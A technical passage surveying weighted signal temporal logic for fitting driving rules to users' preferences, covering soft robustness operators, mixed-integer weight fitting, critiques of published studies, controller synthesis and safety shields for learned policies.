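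The soft maximum is a weighted average, so it can have the wrong sign. In *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2022) give an example in which an "eventually" formula has margins of 0.1, 0, −1 and −2 over four steps. The true robustness is 0.1, so the signal satisfies the formula, but with β = 1 the soft maximum is −0.202, which indicates a violation. Reversing the signs produces a dangerous error. Under "always", margins of −0.1, 0, 1 and 2 have a minimum of −0.1, but the soft minimum is +0.202, so an unlawful drive would appear lawful.

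There are several ways to limit the damage:

- **Bounding the error.** Another common replacement for the maximum is (1/β) ln Σ exp(βxᵢ). According to *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019), it exceeds the true maximum of m values by at most ln(m)/β. For 21 time steps and β = 10, the error is at most 0.30, so a designer can require a larger margin than that.
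- **Erring on the safe side.** *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) combines a soft minimum and a soft maximum that never exceed the true values. A positive score then always means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, but some lawful trajectories get negative scores.
- **Preserving the sign.** Li and colleagues divide the margins by the absolute value of the largest before computing the exponentials. In their example this has the same effect as raising β to 10, and the result is 0.073. In the simplest version of their method, the largest margin, if positive, becomes 1 and contributes exp(β) to the sum, while each other margin can subtract at most 1/(eβ). The sign is therefore right if exp(β) is greater than the number of other margins divided by eβ. A β of 1 is enough for up to eight margins, and a β of 2 for up to 41.

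For fitting alone, it is easier to use the soft operators only during the search and then put the final weights back into the exact formula. The resulting score is sound as long as all the weights are positive. The loss doesn't guarantee positive weights, because its second term limits only their overall size, but writing each weight as the exponential of an unrestricted number does. *STLCG++* (2025) describes the common practice of starting with soft operators and sharpening them towards the end of the search, which also reduces the gap between the soft score and the exact one.

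Karagulle and colleagues set β to 10¹⁰ in their experiments. At that value, a margin that exceeds another by a billionth gets about 22,000 times the other's weight in the average, so the soft operators were almost exact. This kept the scores practically sound but probably left almost no gradient for adjusting most weights, which may be one reason the method struggled. They mention lowering β as a remedy but warn that it could compromise soundness.

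### The exact method

Neither sampling nor gradient descent can show that the weights it finds are the best possible. In 2025 Karagulle and colleagues reformulated the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which a solver can in principle solve to a proven optimum. Their method removes the products of weights in two steps, pruning and a log-transform.

The paper illustrates pruning with the formula ◇[3,5](0 ≤ s ≤ 5) and the signal 5, 6, 7, −1, 4, 2, where only steps 3, 4 and 5 matter.

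| Step | s | Margin for s ≥ 0 | Margin for s ≤ 5 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The robustness is 2, the largest value in the last column. One can picture the calculation as a tree, with "eventually" at the root, three branches for the steps, and two margins at the end of each branch. If a and b are the weights of the two conditions and u₃, u₄ and u₅ are the weights of the steps, the weighted score is

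r = max(u₃ · min(−a, 6b), u₄ · min(4a, b), u₅ · min(2a, 3b)).

All the weights are positive, so the first term is always negative and the other two are always positive, which means the maximum can never come from step 3. Pruning deletes that whole branch, including its positive margin of 6, so the weight u₃ no longer matters for this signal. In general, the algorithm works down from the root and deletes every branch whose robustness differs in sign from that of the whole formula.

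Only positive numbers remain, so it is now possible to take logarithms:

log r = max(log u₄ + min(log 4 + log a, log b), log u₅ + min(log 2 + log a, log 3 + log b)).

The logarithms of the weights become the new unknowns. Since log 4, log 2 and log 3 are constants, every expression inside the minimum and maximum is now linear. Because the logarithm always increases, each minimum and maximum still selects the same term, and the drive with the higher score still has the higher log score.

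For each minimum and maximum, a variable that can be only 0 or 1 records which term is smallest or largest. For each answered pair, another such variable can equal 1 only if the preferred drive has the higher log score, and the solver maximises the sum of the pair variables. The weights are the exponentials of the solution, so they are always positive.

For a signal that violates the formula, pruning leaves only negative numbers. The method takes the logarithms of their absolute values and swaps minimum with maximum. The transformed values can give the wrong order when a pair contains one lawful and one unlawful drive. For example, scores of 0.1 and −0.01 become log 0.1 = −2.3 and −log 0.01 = 4.6, which would put the unlawful drive first. The designer should leave such pairs out of the program, since soundness already fixes their order.

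The proof of optimality is useful even if the weights are no better than those from sampling. If sampling matches only 80 per cent of a user's answers, the designer can't tell whether better weights exist. If the solver proves that 80 per cent is the maximum, the formula is too limited or the user is inconsistent.

Karagulle and colleagues also extend the method to rankings, which they split into pairs, and to demonstrations. For demonstrations, the solver maximises the total score of the drives the user demonstrated. Raising a weight never lowers a lawful drive's score, so the total is highest when every weight is at its upper limit. If that limit is 1, the result is ordinary robustness, whatever the user demonstrated. The paper allows a penalty on large weights, which could prevent this, but neither of its experiments tests learning from demonstrations.

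### How well the weights predicted people's choices

The 2024 study by Karagulle and colleagues had eight participants for each of two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. Each participant compared fifty pairs of lawful drives. The researchers made ten random splits of each participant's pairs, with 35 for training and 15 for testing. They compared the WSTL methods with a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine. Both of these models used six features of each drive, five from the frequencies at which its signals varied and one from its ordinary robustness.

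| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Pedestrian, training | Pedestrian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSTL, random sampling | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| WSTL, gradient descent | 80.2% | 72.4% | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Random sampling had the highest test accuracy in both scenarios, but at the stop sign it led the support vector machine by only 0.3 percentage points, or about four of the 1,200 test predictions. Its lead at the crossing was larger, at 2.7 points, but an improvement of 22 points for a single participant would be enough to produce it. The paper reports no significance tests. The results therefore support the claim that WSTL predicts choices about as well as the other two models, but not that it predicts them better. Different features might have helped those two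 models, since frequencies contain little information about when a car brakes.

Gradient descent did worse than sampling even on the training data, although the researchers started it from eleven different points and reported the best result. It was also much slower, taking so long to converge that they left it out of the pedestrian scenario. These results are stronger evidence against their particular loss and settings than against gradient methods in general.

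In the safety test on one participant's choices, the two competing methods ranked the unlawful drive higher in most pairs when the researchers trained them only on lawful drives. WSTL never ranked the unlawful drive higher.

WSTL's training accuracy rose from 92 to 96 per cent after the researchers added fifty lawful–unlawful pairs, but it would have risen that much even if WSTL had learned nothing from them. WSTL already had 46 of the fifty original pairs right, and soundness guarantees that it gets all fifty new ones right, which makes 96 out of 100.

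Two of the other printed figures don't fit the stated numbers of pairs. No whole number of pairs out of fifty gives Bradley–Terry's test accuracy of 87 per cent with the extra pairs, and none out of a hundred gives the support vector machine's training accuracy of 85.33 per cent. These figures may be averages over several runs, or the sets may have had different sizes. This doubt doesn't affect the more important finding that both models did poorly without unlawful examples, though that finding comes from one person's answers in one scenario.

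### Robot and Formula 1 experiments

Karagulle and colleagues tested the exact method in 2025 on the robot navigation task that they later used for the rank-realizability test. They generated ten trajectories with random weights, arranged them in five pairs and made up an answer for each. They then made a second set of answers by reversing one of the five, and a third by reversing all of them. For each set, they used the solver to fit weights and then computed the trajectory with the highest weighted robustness under those weights. The three resulting trajectories were visibly different.

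The researchers conclude that the method responds to even small changes in preferences. But the formula has at least 64 weights on time points alone, and five answers leave most of them undetermined. Different sets of weights that fit the same answers might produce different trajectories. A stronger test would refit the same answers from several starting points and check whether the trajectory stays the same. The experiment also had no human users, so it can't show whether anyone would have liked the results.

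For the Formula 1 experiment, the researchers fitted the weights to the Monza races of 2021, 2022 and 2024 and tested them on the 2025 race. They left out 2023 because a false start had shortened the race. Accuracy was the share of pairs of cars that the weighted formula put in the right order.

The solver started from the best of 10,000 random draws and stopped after four hours. For comparison, the researchers repeated random sampling 1,000 times with 10,000 draws each. They also tried a version of the formula without the clause about lap times. In the table, the sampling results are means ± standard deviations over the 1,000 repeats.

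| Formula | Cars | Sampling, training | Sampling, test | MILP, training | MILP, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Finishers only | 86.7% | 82.5 ± 2.6% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| Full | All | 81.2% | 78.8 ± 10.4% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| No lap times | Finishers only | 86.7% | 82.5 ± 2.5% | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| No lap times | All | 81.3% | 78.9 ± 10.0% | 90.2% | 64.7% |

The solver always fitted the training races better than the average sampling run, by 4 to 9 points. On the 2025 race, it beat the sampling average in only one of four cases. Its 6.5-point lead there was smaller than the standard deviation of the sampling results and came from a single race.

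The solver had a time limit, so the researchers don't claim that it found the best possible weights. The training results in the table suggest that it didn't. Among finishers, the full formula reached 92.9 per cent accuracy in training and the shorter one 93.9. If every finisher satisfies the lap-time clause, a large enough weight on that clause keeps it from ever determining a score, and the full formula then ranks the cars as the shorter one does. Its best training accuracy should therefore be at least as high. The difference might come from the penalty on the size of the weights or from a search that stopped too soon.

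The last row shows clear overfitting. With all cars included, the shorter formula ordered 90.2 per cent of the training pairs correctly but only 64.7 per cent of those in the 2025 race, or 123 out of 190. Guessing would get about 95 right. The full formula ordered 162 correctly, though it fitted the training races less closely.

Karagulle and colleagues suggest a stronger penalty on the weights or a more representative formula as remedies. A designer who chose the full formula because of its result in 2025 would need another race to test it fairly. The paper also doesn't compare its predictions with the simplest baseline, that cars finish in the order they start.

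### How to spot overfitting

The usual check is to keep some answers out of the fitting and see how well the weights predict them. A large drop in accuracy on these answers compared with the training answers is a warning sign, and it occurred in the 12-question driving study by Karagulle and colleagues. If the true accuracy is 77 per cent, the result on 15 answers has a standard error of about 11 points, so one split that small can't distinguish a good fit from a mediocre one. Averaging over several splits, as in the 2024 study, helps, but the splits reuse the same fifty answers. The answers kept out should also involve drives that don't appear in the training pairs, because if the training data include "D over A" and "A over B", any weights that match both will also get "D over B" right.

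Repeated questions give a second check, because they show the highest accuracy any model could be expected to reach. Suppose a user gives the same answer to a repeated question 80 per cent of the time, and is equally likely to slip on every question. The chance of a slip is about 11 per cent, so a perfect model of the user's taste would match only about 89 per cent of their answers. If the weights match 97 per cent of the training answers, they are probably fitting some of the slips.

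Another useful check is to fit the weights several times and compare their predictions on new drives. When the Formula 1 researchers included all cars, the training accuracy of their 1,000 sampling runs had a standard deviation of less than one point, but their accuracy on the 2025 race had a standard deviation of about ten points. Weights that fit past races equally well made very different predictions about the next one, so the training data weren't enough to determine which weights were right. This check requires no new answers from the user because it only compares predictions about drives the user hasn't seen.

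The designer can also replace the user's answers with coin flips and fit the weights again. If 1,000 draws of the weights made independent predictions, the best draw would typically match 27 of 35 coin flips, or 77 per cent. Different weights in the same formula often make the same predictions, so the real figure should be lower, but it is easy to measure. If the weights fit random answers almost as well as real ones, the training accuracy is little evidence that they reflect the user's preferences. This is a particular risk with very expressive formulas, because a formula that is rank-realizable in the sense of Karagulle and colleagues can match every possible ranking of the training drives, including a random one.

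If these checks reveal overfitting, the designer can ask more questions or reduce the number of weights to learn. The 2024 method lets the designer fix some weights in advance. For example, the designer could set all 21 weights of an "always" over 21 time steps to 1 and learn only the weights between clauses. The formula could then no longer represent a preference about when something happens, but a dozen answers might be enough to fit the remaining weights.

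## Computing a controller that obeys the rules and fits the user

Software can use the fitted weights to score any drive, but controlling a car requires throttle, brake and steering commands. Synthesis finds these commands by searching over the input sequences that the vehicle can carry out, using the model to predict the trajectory each would produce, and choosing the sequence whose predicted trajectory has the highest weighted robustness. The resulting drive is usually one the user has never seen.

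Suppose that a car can trade clearance for time, and that its clearance margin c (in metres) and deadline margin d (in seconds) can take any positive values with c + d ≤ 5. The score is again the smaller of c and k · d, where k is the ratio of the deadline weight to the clearance weight. The best drive makes the two equal:

| k | Clearance margin | Deadline margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
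| 0.5 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 4.55 |

The first two rows are drives A and D from the earlier comparison. At k = 0.5, a user would rank drive B, which has margins of 1.5 and 3, first among the recorded drives, but the search finds a drive that is better on both margins.

### Turning minimum and maximum into linear constraints

The minimum in the score is not linear, but a solver can handle it by maximising an extra variable z, subject to z ≤ c, z ≤ k · d and c + d ≤ 5. The term k · d is linear because k is now a fixed number. At the optimum, z equals the smaller of c and k · d, which is the score. Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026), in *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, point out that such common bounds are exact because "and" involves no choice.

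"Or" does involve a choice. Suppose the car may pass a crossing either before a pedestrian arrives, with margin a, or after she has left, with margin b. The score is the larger of the two, and a variable q that can only be 0 or 1 selects one of them:

z ≤ a + M(1 − q) and z ≤ b + Mq.

M is a number larger than any margin that could occur. If q = 1, the first constraint becomes z ≤ a and the second has no effect. If q = 0, the roles are reversed. "Always" works like "and", and "eventually" works like "or" with one option per time step. Together with a linear model of the vehicle, these constraints form a MILP.

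M should be no larger than necessary, because solvers accept values very close to whole numbers as whole. If M = 10,000, a solver may count q = 0.99999 as 1, which lets z exceed the true margin by 0.1. A drive with a reported score of 0.05 could then break the rule.

*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) gives two encodings of this general kind, which can also maximise robustness, and applies them to simplified models of a small power grid and a building's heating and ventilation. Later encodings use fewer whole-number variables. In *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (2022), "and" needs no such variables, and the number needed for "or" grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. An "eventually" over 21 steps needs five, because five variables that are each zero or one can label up to 32 options.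 Cardona, Kamale and Vasile (2025), in *STL and wSTL control synthesis*, also build their encoding around disjunctions, and it covers both weighted and ordinary formulas.

*A Flexible and Efficient Temporal Logic Tool for Python* (Cardona, Leahy and colleagues, 2023) describes PyTeLo, which generates these constraints automatically. The tool reads a formula as text, breaks it into a tree of operators and adds constraints for each one. The designer adds the vehicle model as further linear constraints and passes the whole program to a solver such as Gurobi. PyTeLo accepts weights, but the designer should check that it uses the same definition of weighted robustness that was used for fitting, because changing the definition can reverse the ranking of drives A and B even when the weights stay the same, as it did with the two versions of WSTL.

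The objective can also penalise large inputs and states far from zero. In the PyTeLo paper's example, adding these penalties changed the trajectory, but it satisfied the formula with or without them. Without such penalties, the car may brake and accelerate pointlessly for most of the trip, because the weighted robustness depends only on the trip's worst moment.

### What makes the problem slow to solve

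Solving time depends mainly on the number of choices. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Smith and Leahy (2026) describe the MILP approach's complexity as exponential in both the formula's time bound and its number of predicates, and nested operators increase it further.

Even a simple distance rule can contain many choices. "Stay at least two metres from the pedestrian" keeps the car out of a circle, which linear constraints cannot describe exactly. A designer can replace the circle with a square and require the car to be in front of it, behind it, to its left or to its right. Over ten seconds at ten steps per second, this four-way choice occurs 100 times, giving about 10⁶⁰ combinations. A good solver rules out most combinations without trying them, but shortening the time step to 0.05 seconds would still double the number of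 four-way choices to 200.

Smith and Leahy tested a different kind of solver, which reasons directly about logical conditions. On random tasks for teams of robots moving between regions, it was 50 to 96 per cent faster than SCIP, an open-source MILP solver, but slower than Gurobi, a commercial one. The method so far handles only movement on a network of regions, so it would not yet replace a MILP for a car whose position and speed vary continuously.

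A method without whole-number variables must still choose between ways of satisfying the formula. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues show this with a system that picks a number u between −1 and 1 and must land either between 1.5 and 2.5 or between −1.5 and −0.5. Only the second target is within reach. An existing method replaces the yes-or-no choice with adjustable shares that add up to 1, but a solver that starts above u = 0.5 is closer to the first target. It can move to u = 1, miss that target and never find the solution at −0.5. Their own method lists the sets of conditions that would each satisfy the formula, ranks them using an approximate trajectory and tries them one at a time. A bad ranking slows the search but cannot rule out a workable option. The method also works for nonlinear models, although the underlying solver may still fail to find a solution for an option that has one.

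Sampling-based planners instead grow a tree of random motions until one branch satisfies the formula. *Automaton-Guided Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ho, Ilyes and colleagues, 2022) guides this growth with an automaton built from the formula, and its planner can handle nonlinear vehicle models. The planner is probabilistically complete, meaning that if a solution exists, the chance of finding it approaches 1 as the search continues. However, it is not guaranteed to find one within the next tenth of a second. Linard and colleagues (2023) combined sampling-based planning with preferences written in STL.

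### Planning once or at every step

The simplest controller computes the whole trajectory before the car moves. Its guarantee holds if events match the model's predictions. Model predictive control instead computes a plan, carries out only its first input, measures the new state and plans again. *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (2015) notes that this approach often performs well in practice, even though the sequence of plans is not guaranteed to be the best overall.

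Replanning corrects for surprises, but it creates three problems for temporal rules. The first is that the planner must remember what has already happened. A car that has stopped at a stop sign may drive on, but a planner that evaluates the rule from scratch will make it stop again. The planner therefore has to keep the recorded past as fixed values in the formula. *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), which trains a controller from a formula and a few expert demonstrations, gives the controller the trajectory so far for this reason.

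Past behaviour can also stop the user's preferences from affecting the controller's choices. If the car has already passed a cyclist with a weighted margin of 1.5, its score on an "always" rule cannot exceed 1.5 for the rest of the drive, so all later behaviour with larger margins gets the same score. A designer could enforce the rule over the whole drive but compute the preference score only from the current moment on.

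Finally, a plan that is lawful for the next few seconds may leave the car with no lawful way to continue, such as when it is 30 metres from an occupied crossing at a speed that needs 48 metres to stop. One precaution is to require every plan to end with the car stopped somewhere lawful, so that it can finish the old plan if the solver doesn't find a new one in time. Some runtime filters rely on a similar fallback. Finishing the old plan protects the car only while that plan's predictions about other road users remain correct.

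### The 4C method

The 2024 driving studies did not cover the step from learned weights to a controller. For that step, the 2025 paper by Karagulle and colleagues refers to 4C ("custom-and-correct-by-construction controller synthesis"), which Karagulle, Valdez Calderon and Ozay published in 2024. 4C first learns the weights with the active questioning method, then computes a trajectory with PyTeLo.

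A controller that maximises only the weighted robustness is guaranteed to produce a trajectory that satisfies the formula, provided at least one trajectory of the model has positive robustness. The best score is at least as high as that trajectory's, so it is also positive, and by soundness the controller's trajectory satisfies the formula. Any positive score is enough, so a designer can stop the solver before it reaches the exact optimum, as long as the score is already safely above zero.

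The condition that some trajectory has positive robustness is stricter than it looks. For example, the stop-sign rule fails it until the designer repairs the rule's speed conditions as described earlier.

Maximising the score alone can also produce strange driving, because the formula covers only what its author thought to mention. 4C therefore adds a demonstration by the user and minimises

J(x, x̄) − λ · r,

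subject to the vehicle model and r > 0. Here r is the weighted robustness, J measures how far the trajectory x strays from the demonstration x̄, and λ sets the balance between the two. From the user's demonstrations, 4C picks the one that scores highest under the learned weights. The constraint r > 0 is essential, since a small λ would otherwise let the car copy an unlawful demonstration. If the rules are impossible to satisfy, the constraint makes the solver report this, whereas the version without a constraint would return the least bad violation.

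J adds up the differences in position, speed and heading over all time steps. Each metre of difference along the road adds 0.2 to J per step, so driving one metre ahead of the demonstration for 100 steps adds 20. At λ = 100, a gain of 0.2 in weighted robustness offsets this, and at λ = 1,000 a gain of 0.02 is enough. Multiplying both weights of an outermost "and" by ten leaves every ranking unchanged but has the same effect on this balance as multiplying λ by ten. A designer who wants one λ to have the same effect for every user must therefore first bring all users' weights to a common scale.

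### Tests of 4C in simulation

In the test scenario, a car approaches an intersection while a pedestrian crosses. The car must always stay at least two metres from the pedestrian, reach a goal region and respect loose limits on acceleration and jerk. The researchers tried three sets of weights. In the first, every weight was 1. The second came from a simulated user's answers, and the third came from the same answers reversed.

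With λ = 0, all three produced nearly the same drive as the demonstration. With λ = 100 and λ = 1,000, they moved away from it. With the reversed answers, the car went through the intersection before the pedestrian arrived, although the demonstration had ended short of her. Without the demonstration, the cars slowed down or steered towards the edge of the lane to gain distance. The researchers considered this less likely on a real road.

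They also supplied a demonstration that came too close to the pedestrian. With λ = 1,000, all three sets of weights gave trajectories that satisfied the formula. The constraint guarantees this result within the model, so the test mainly confirms that the software works.

The optimisation uses a forecast of the pedestrian's position at every future step. An error in this forecast may only cause a delay if the car waits, but a car that passes in front of her relies on her walking no faster than predicted. A margin in time as well as distance would help. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) gives a MILP that guarantees the specification still holds if events shift in time by up to a chosen amount.

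### The pilot with four people

Four people drove the scenario in a desktop simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, discarded any of their drives they disliked, and answered up to 20 comparison questions. For each person, the researchers then generated a blended trajectory with λ = 100 and a comparison trajectory. Participants judged the blend against the comparison trajectory and against their own demonstration, without knowing which was which.

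Three of the four preferred the blend to the comparison trajectory, which they found unnatural. Three also preferred their own demonstration to the blend because it seemed smoother.

It isn't clear what the comparison trajectory was. The paper says it used λ = 1 "with J(x, x̄)". Read literally, this is another blend, much closer to the demonstration, and it would be odd for participants to call that unnatural when they liked the demonstration itself. The text probably should have said that J was zero, so the trajectory maximised weighted robustness alone. This would also fit the researchers' conclusion that combining preferences with demonstrations makes driving more natural.

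Even on that reading, the pilot provides little evidence about personalisation. If four people chose at random, three or more would favour a given option 31 per cent of the time. Both generated trajectories used the participant's learned weights, so neither comparison tests whether those weights were better than another person's weights or than weights all set to 1. The researchers deliberately kept the study small and warn against broad conclusions.

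### How thin a margin the weights allow

A positive score guarantees that the car obeys the rule, but not that it does so by a wide margin. Drive A keeps 4 metres of clearance beyond the required distance, and drive B keeps only 1.5. Synthesis can produce drives with much smaller margins. A user who prefers B to D and D to A has told the software only that k is below 0.75. In the example at the start of this section, values of k in that range produce drives with a clearance margin of 2.1 metres and also drives with a margin of a few centimetres, which the user never saw.

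The usual remedy is to maximise the weighted score while requiring the ordinary, unweighted robustness to be at least some fixed δ. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues impose such a minimum in their problem, partly because numerical solvers cannot enforce a strict "greater than zero". The cost is a smaller range of drives for the user to choose from:

| Minimum δ for both margins | Clearance margins still available |
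|---|---|
| 0 | anything between 0 and 5 |
| 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 only |
| above 2.5 | none |

A single δ for the whole formula is too coarse to protect clearance specifically. At δ = 1.25, it would rule out drive A, which has the most clearance but only one second to spare, and keep B. A designer worried about the pedestrian would do better to set a minimum for clearance alone. A minimum of 2 metres removes B and keeps A and D.

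It's best to add this minimum as a separate constraint and leave the learned formula unchanged. If the designer raised the formula's threshold from two metres to four, every clearance margin would shrink by two metres, and the weights would no longer reproduce the user's ranking of drives.

### When the car differs from the model

The 4C researchers suggest that participants found the blend less smooth because the simulated car could not follow it exactly. The bicycle model of the car's motion includes products and trigonometric functions of speed and heading, but a MILP must be linear. The researchers therefore used a linear approximation of the motion around the car's state at the start of the demonstration.

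The published example uses a speed of 0.5 metres per second. In that model, a car pointing 0.1 radians (about six degrees) to one side moves five centimetres sideways in a second, whatever its speed. A real car travelling at 10 metres per second would move about a metre. A plan that steers around a pedestrian could therefore obey the rules in the model but take a real car somewhere quite different. When the researchers replayed the trajectories, an ordinary feedback controller corrected for such errors, but the published results cover participants' preferences, not whether the car still kept its distance.

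The linear model can also contain mistakes. In the code printed with the PyTeLo example, the second input is multiplied by the wrong matrix entry, which is zero, so the second signal could never change. This is probably a misprint, but a solver would still accept it and return a proof about the wrong system.

If the designer can show that the car always stays within half a metre of its planned path, adding half a metre to the required clearance allows for the error. This works only if the bound holds in every condition the guarantee is meant to cover, including wet roads and worn tyres.

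### What happens between the samples

The MILP checks rules only at the sampled times. In Karagulle and colleagues' robot navigation task, the robot must avoid the square between 3 and 6 on both axes. A robot at (2.9, 5.5) at one step and (3.5, 6.1) at the next is outside the square both times, but the straight path between the two points cuts through one corner.

The possible error depends on speed and the time between samples. If the distance to a standing pedestrian can change by at most L metres per second, then between samples Δ seconds apart it can fall below the smaller sampled value by at most LΔ/2. At 50 km/h with samples every 0.1 seconds, this is 0.7 metres, so a sampled distance of two metres guarantees only 1.3 metres. At 30 metres per second, the top speed allowed in 4C, the same sampled distance guarantees only 0.5 metres. Adding LΔ/2 to the required distance accounts for this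 error but further reduces the choice of drives. With the half-metre for tracking errors, the clearance margin in the example must be at least 1.2 metres, and all users with a k below about 0.32 receive the same drive.

More precise methods avoid some of this loss. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) builds on a technique that adds a variable to the vehicle model for each "always" rule. The variable grows whenever the car breaks the rule, even between samples, so requiring it not to grow enforces the rule throughout. The paper extends this idea to "eventually" and "until". For "eventually", sampling causes the opposite error, because it can miss that the car reached its goal between two samples.

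Their method replaces the minimum with a smooth score that is positive when the rules are met and negative when they are broken. When all margins are positive, the score is close to their geometric mean, which gives about 2.0 for drive A, 2.1 for B and 2.4 for D. Drive C, which came half a metre too close, scores about −0.35 however many seconds it has to spare. The continuous-time version is accurate only to within a small parameter that the designer chooses, so a little extra margin is still sensible.

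The method handles nonlinear models and needs no whole-number variables. The researchers demonstrated it on a simple point-mass system and a simulated quadrotor, without user preferences. Its smooth score ranks D first, then B, then A, so weights learned for the minimum cannot simply be reused with it. A designer would have to either use the method only to enforce the rules and add the user's score separately, or fit new weights to the smooth score.

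Uzun and Açıkmeşe also survey planners that describe the path as a Bézier curve, a smooth curve shaped by a few control points. The curve never leaves the smallest convex region containing its control points, so if they are all on the safe side of a straight boundary, the whole curve is too. Some of these planners use mixed-integer optimisation, so they suit learned WSTL weights better. However, constraining the control points can keep the curve further from the boundary than necessary, and the real car must still follow the curve.

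## Enforcing the rules around a learned policy

The controllers in the previous section put the user's score and the rules into one optimisation problem, so the score must take a form that a solver accepts. The other main design handles the score and the rules separately. A learning algorithm first fits a policy, a function that maps the current state to an action, to the user's feedback. The policy can take any form and is often a neural network. A component called a safety filter or shield then checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any that could break the rules.

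Manganaris and colleagues explain that a learned policy needs supervision because deep networks are hard to interpret, cope badly with situations unlike their training data and can fail when someone manipulates their inputs. For cars, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, suggest using temporal logic for lanes, red lights and speed limits, and leaving the driver's personal preferences, such as arriving quickly but driving smoothly, to the learning algorithm.

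### Computing a shield

A shield can enforce only safety rules in the technical sense, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "Never enter the conference room" is a safety rule. So is "Stop within four seconds", because after four seconds it is clear whether the robot has stopped in time. "Eventually reach the goal" is not a safety rule, because a robot that hasn't reached the goal yet may still do so.

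Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a corridor of four cells. Only cells 2 and 3 are wet, and cell 4 is a doorway. A person in the room beyond is always at the far end, at a desk beside the doorway, or in the doorway. In each time step, the person moves at most one place, and then the robot moves one cell or waits. The robot must never enter the doorway while the person is there, and must never spend three steps in a row on the wet floor. The user has always preferred the quickest delivery, so the learned policy heads straight across.

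The software computes the shield in four steps:

1. It turns the rules into an automaton, a machine that reads the run one step at a time. For the wet-floor rule, □¬(wet ∧ ○wet ∧ ○○wet), where ○ means "next", the automaton counts consecutive wet steps and enters an error state at the third.
2. It combines the automaton with a model of the surroundings. The model can be coarse, but it must allow everything that can really happen. Here it says that the person moves at most one place per step and never walks into the robot. Each combined state records the robot's cell, the count of wet steps and the person's place, and 17 such states break no rule.
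3. It solves a game in which the person tries to force a violation and the robot tries to prevent one. The software deletes every state in which the person has a move that leaves the robot no lawful reply. It then deletes every state from which the person can force the robot into a deleted one, and repeats this until nothing changes.
4. It allows an action only if the action leads to a state that remains.

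In the corridor, the software deletes two states. In both, the robot is in cell 3 on its second wet step, with the person either at the desk or in the doorway. The person may be in the doorway at the next step, so the robot couldn't move forward, and waiting or going back would be its third wet step. From each of the other 15 states, the robot can always keep both rules. The shield therefore treats a robot in cell 2 as follows:

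| Wet steps so far | Person | Back | Wait | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far end | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | Desk | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 1 | Doorway | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 2 | Anywhere | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

If the person is at the desk, the shield blocks the step forward that the user would prefer, because whether the robot could then keep to the rules would depend on the person's next move. The step itself breaks no rule, and the person may well stay seated.

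Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. It can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the policy's choice afterwards and correct it if it is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the policy can also rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. If the policy in the corridor ranks waiting second, the robot waits in cell 2, after which it can only go back. It may then move back and forth between cells 1 and 2 for as long as the person stays at the desk, obeying every rule but making no deliveries.

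A larger example in the same paper is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Once the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in up to two litres per second, and up to one litre per second can flow out. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain three litres.

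Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield never lets the system break the specification if the surroundings behave as the model allows. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in the model, it could lead to a violation that the policy could no longer prevent. Like all such proofs, these hold only within the model, so a person who runs from the far end to the doorway in one step could still catch the robot on the wet floor. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) addresses surroundings whose inner workings the designer can't inspect, but its safety game still takes a finite-state model as input.

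Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for a grid world, a simulated car and the water tank in two seconds or less each. The shielded learners followed their rules throughout training and usually learned faster than unshielded ones. Heavy penalties were a poor substitute for a shield, since an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions scored lower than the other versions. All the rewards were fixed numbers rather than human feedback, so the experiments don't show how users feel about a robot that overrules their preferences.

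### Control barrier functions

Shields of this kind choose among a finite number of actions. For systems whose position and speed vary continuously, designers often use a control barrier function instead. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the input. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive exactly where the system is safe. It is a control barrier function if, in every state, some input u satisfies

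∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) > −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and α(h) is often a constant times h. h can fall quickly deep inside the safe region but cannot fall at the border, where h = 0, so a system that starts safe and satisfies the inequality stays safe.

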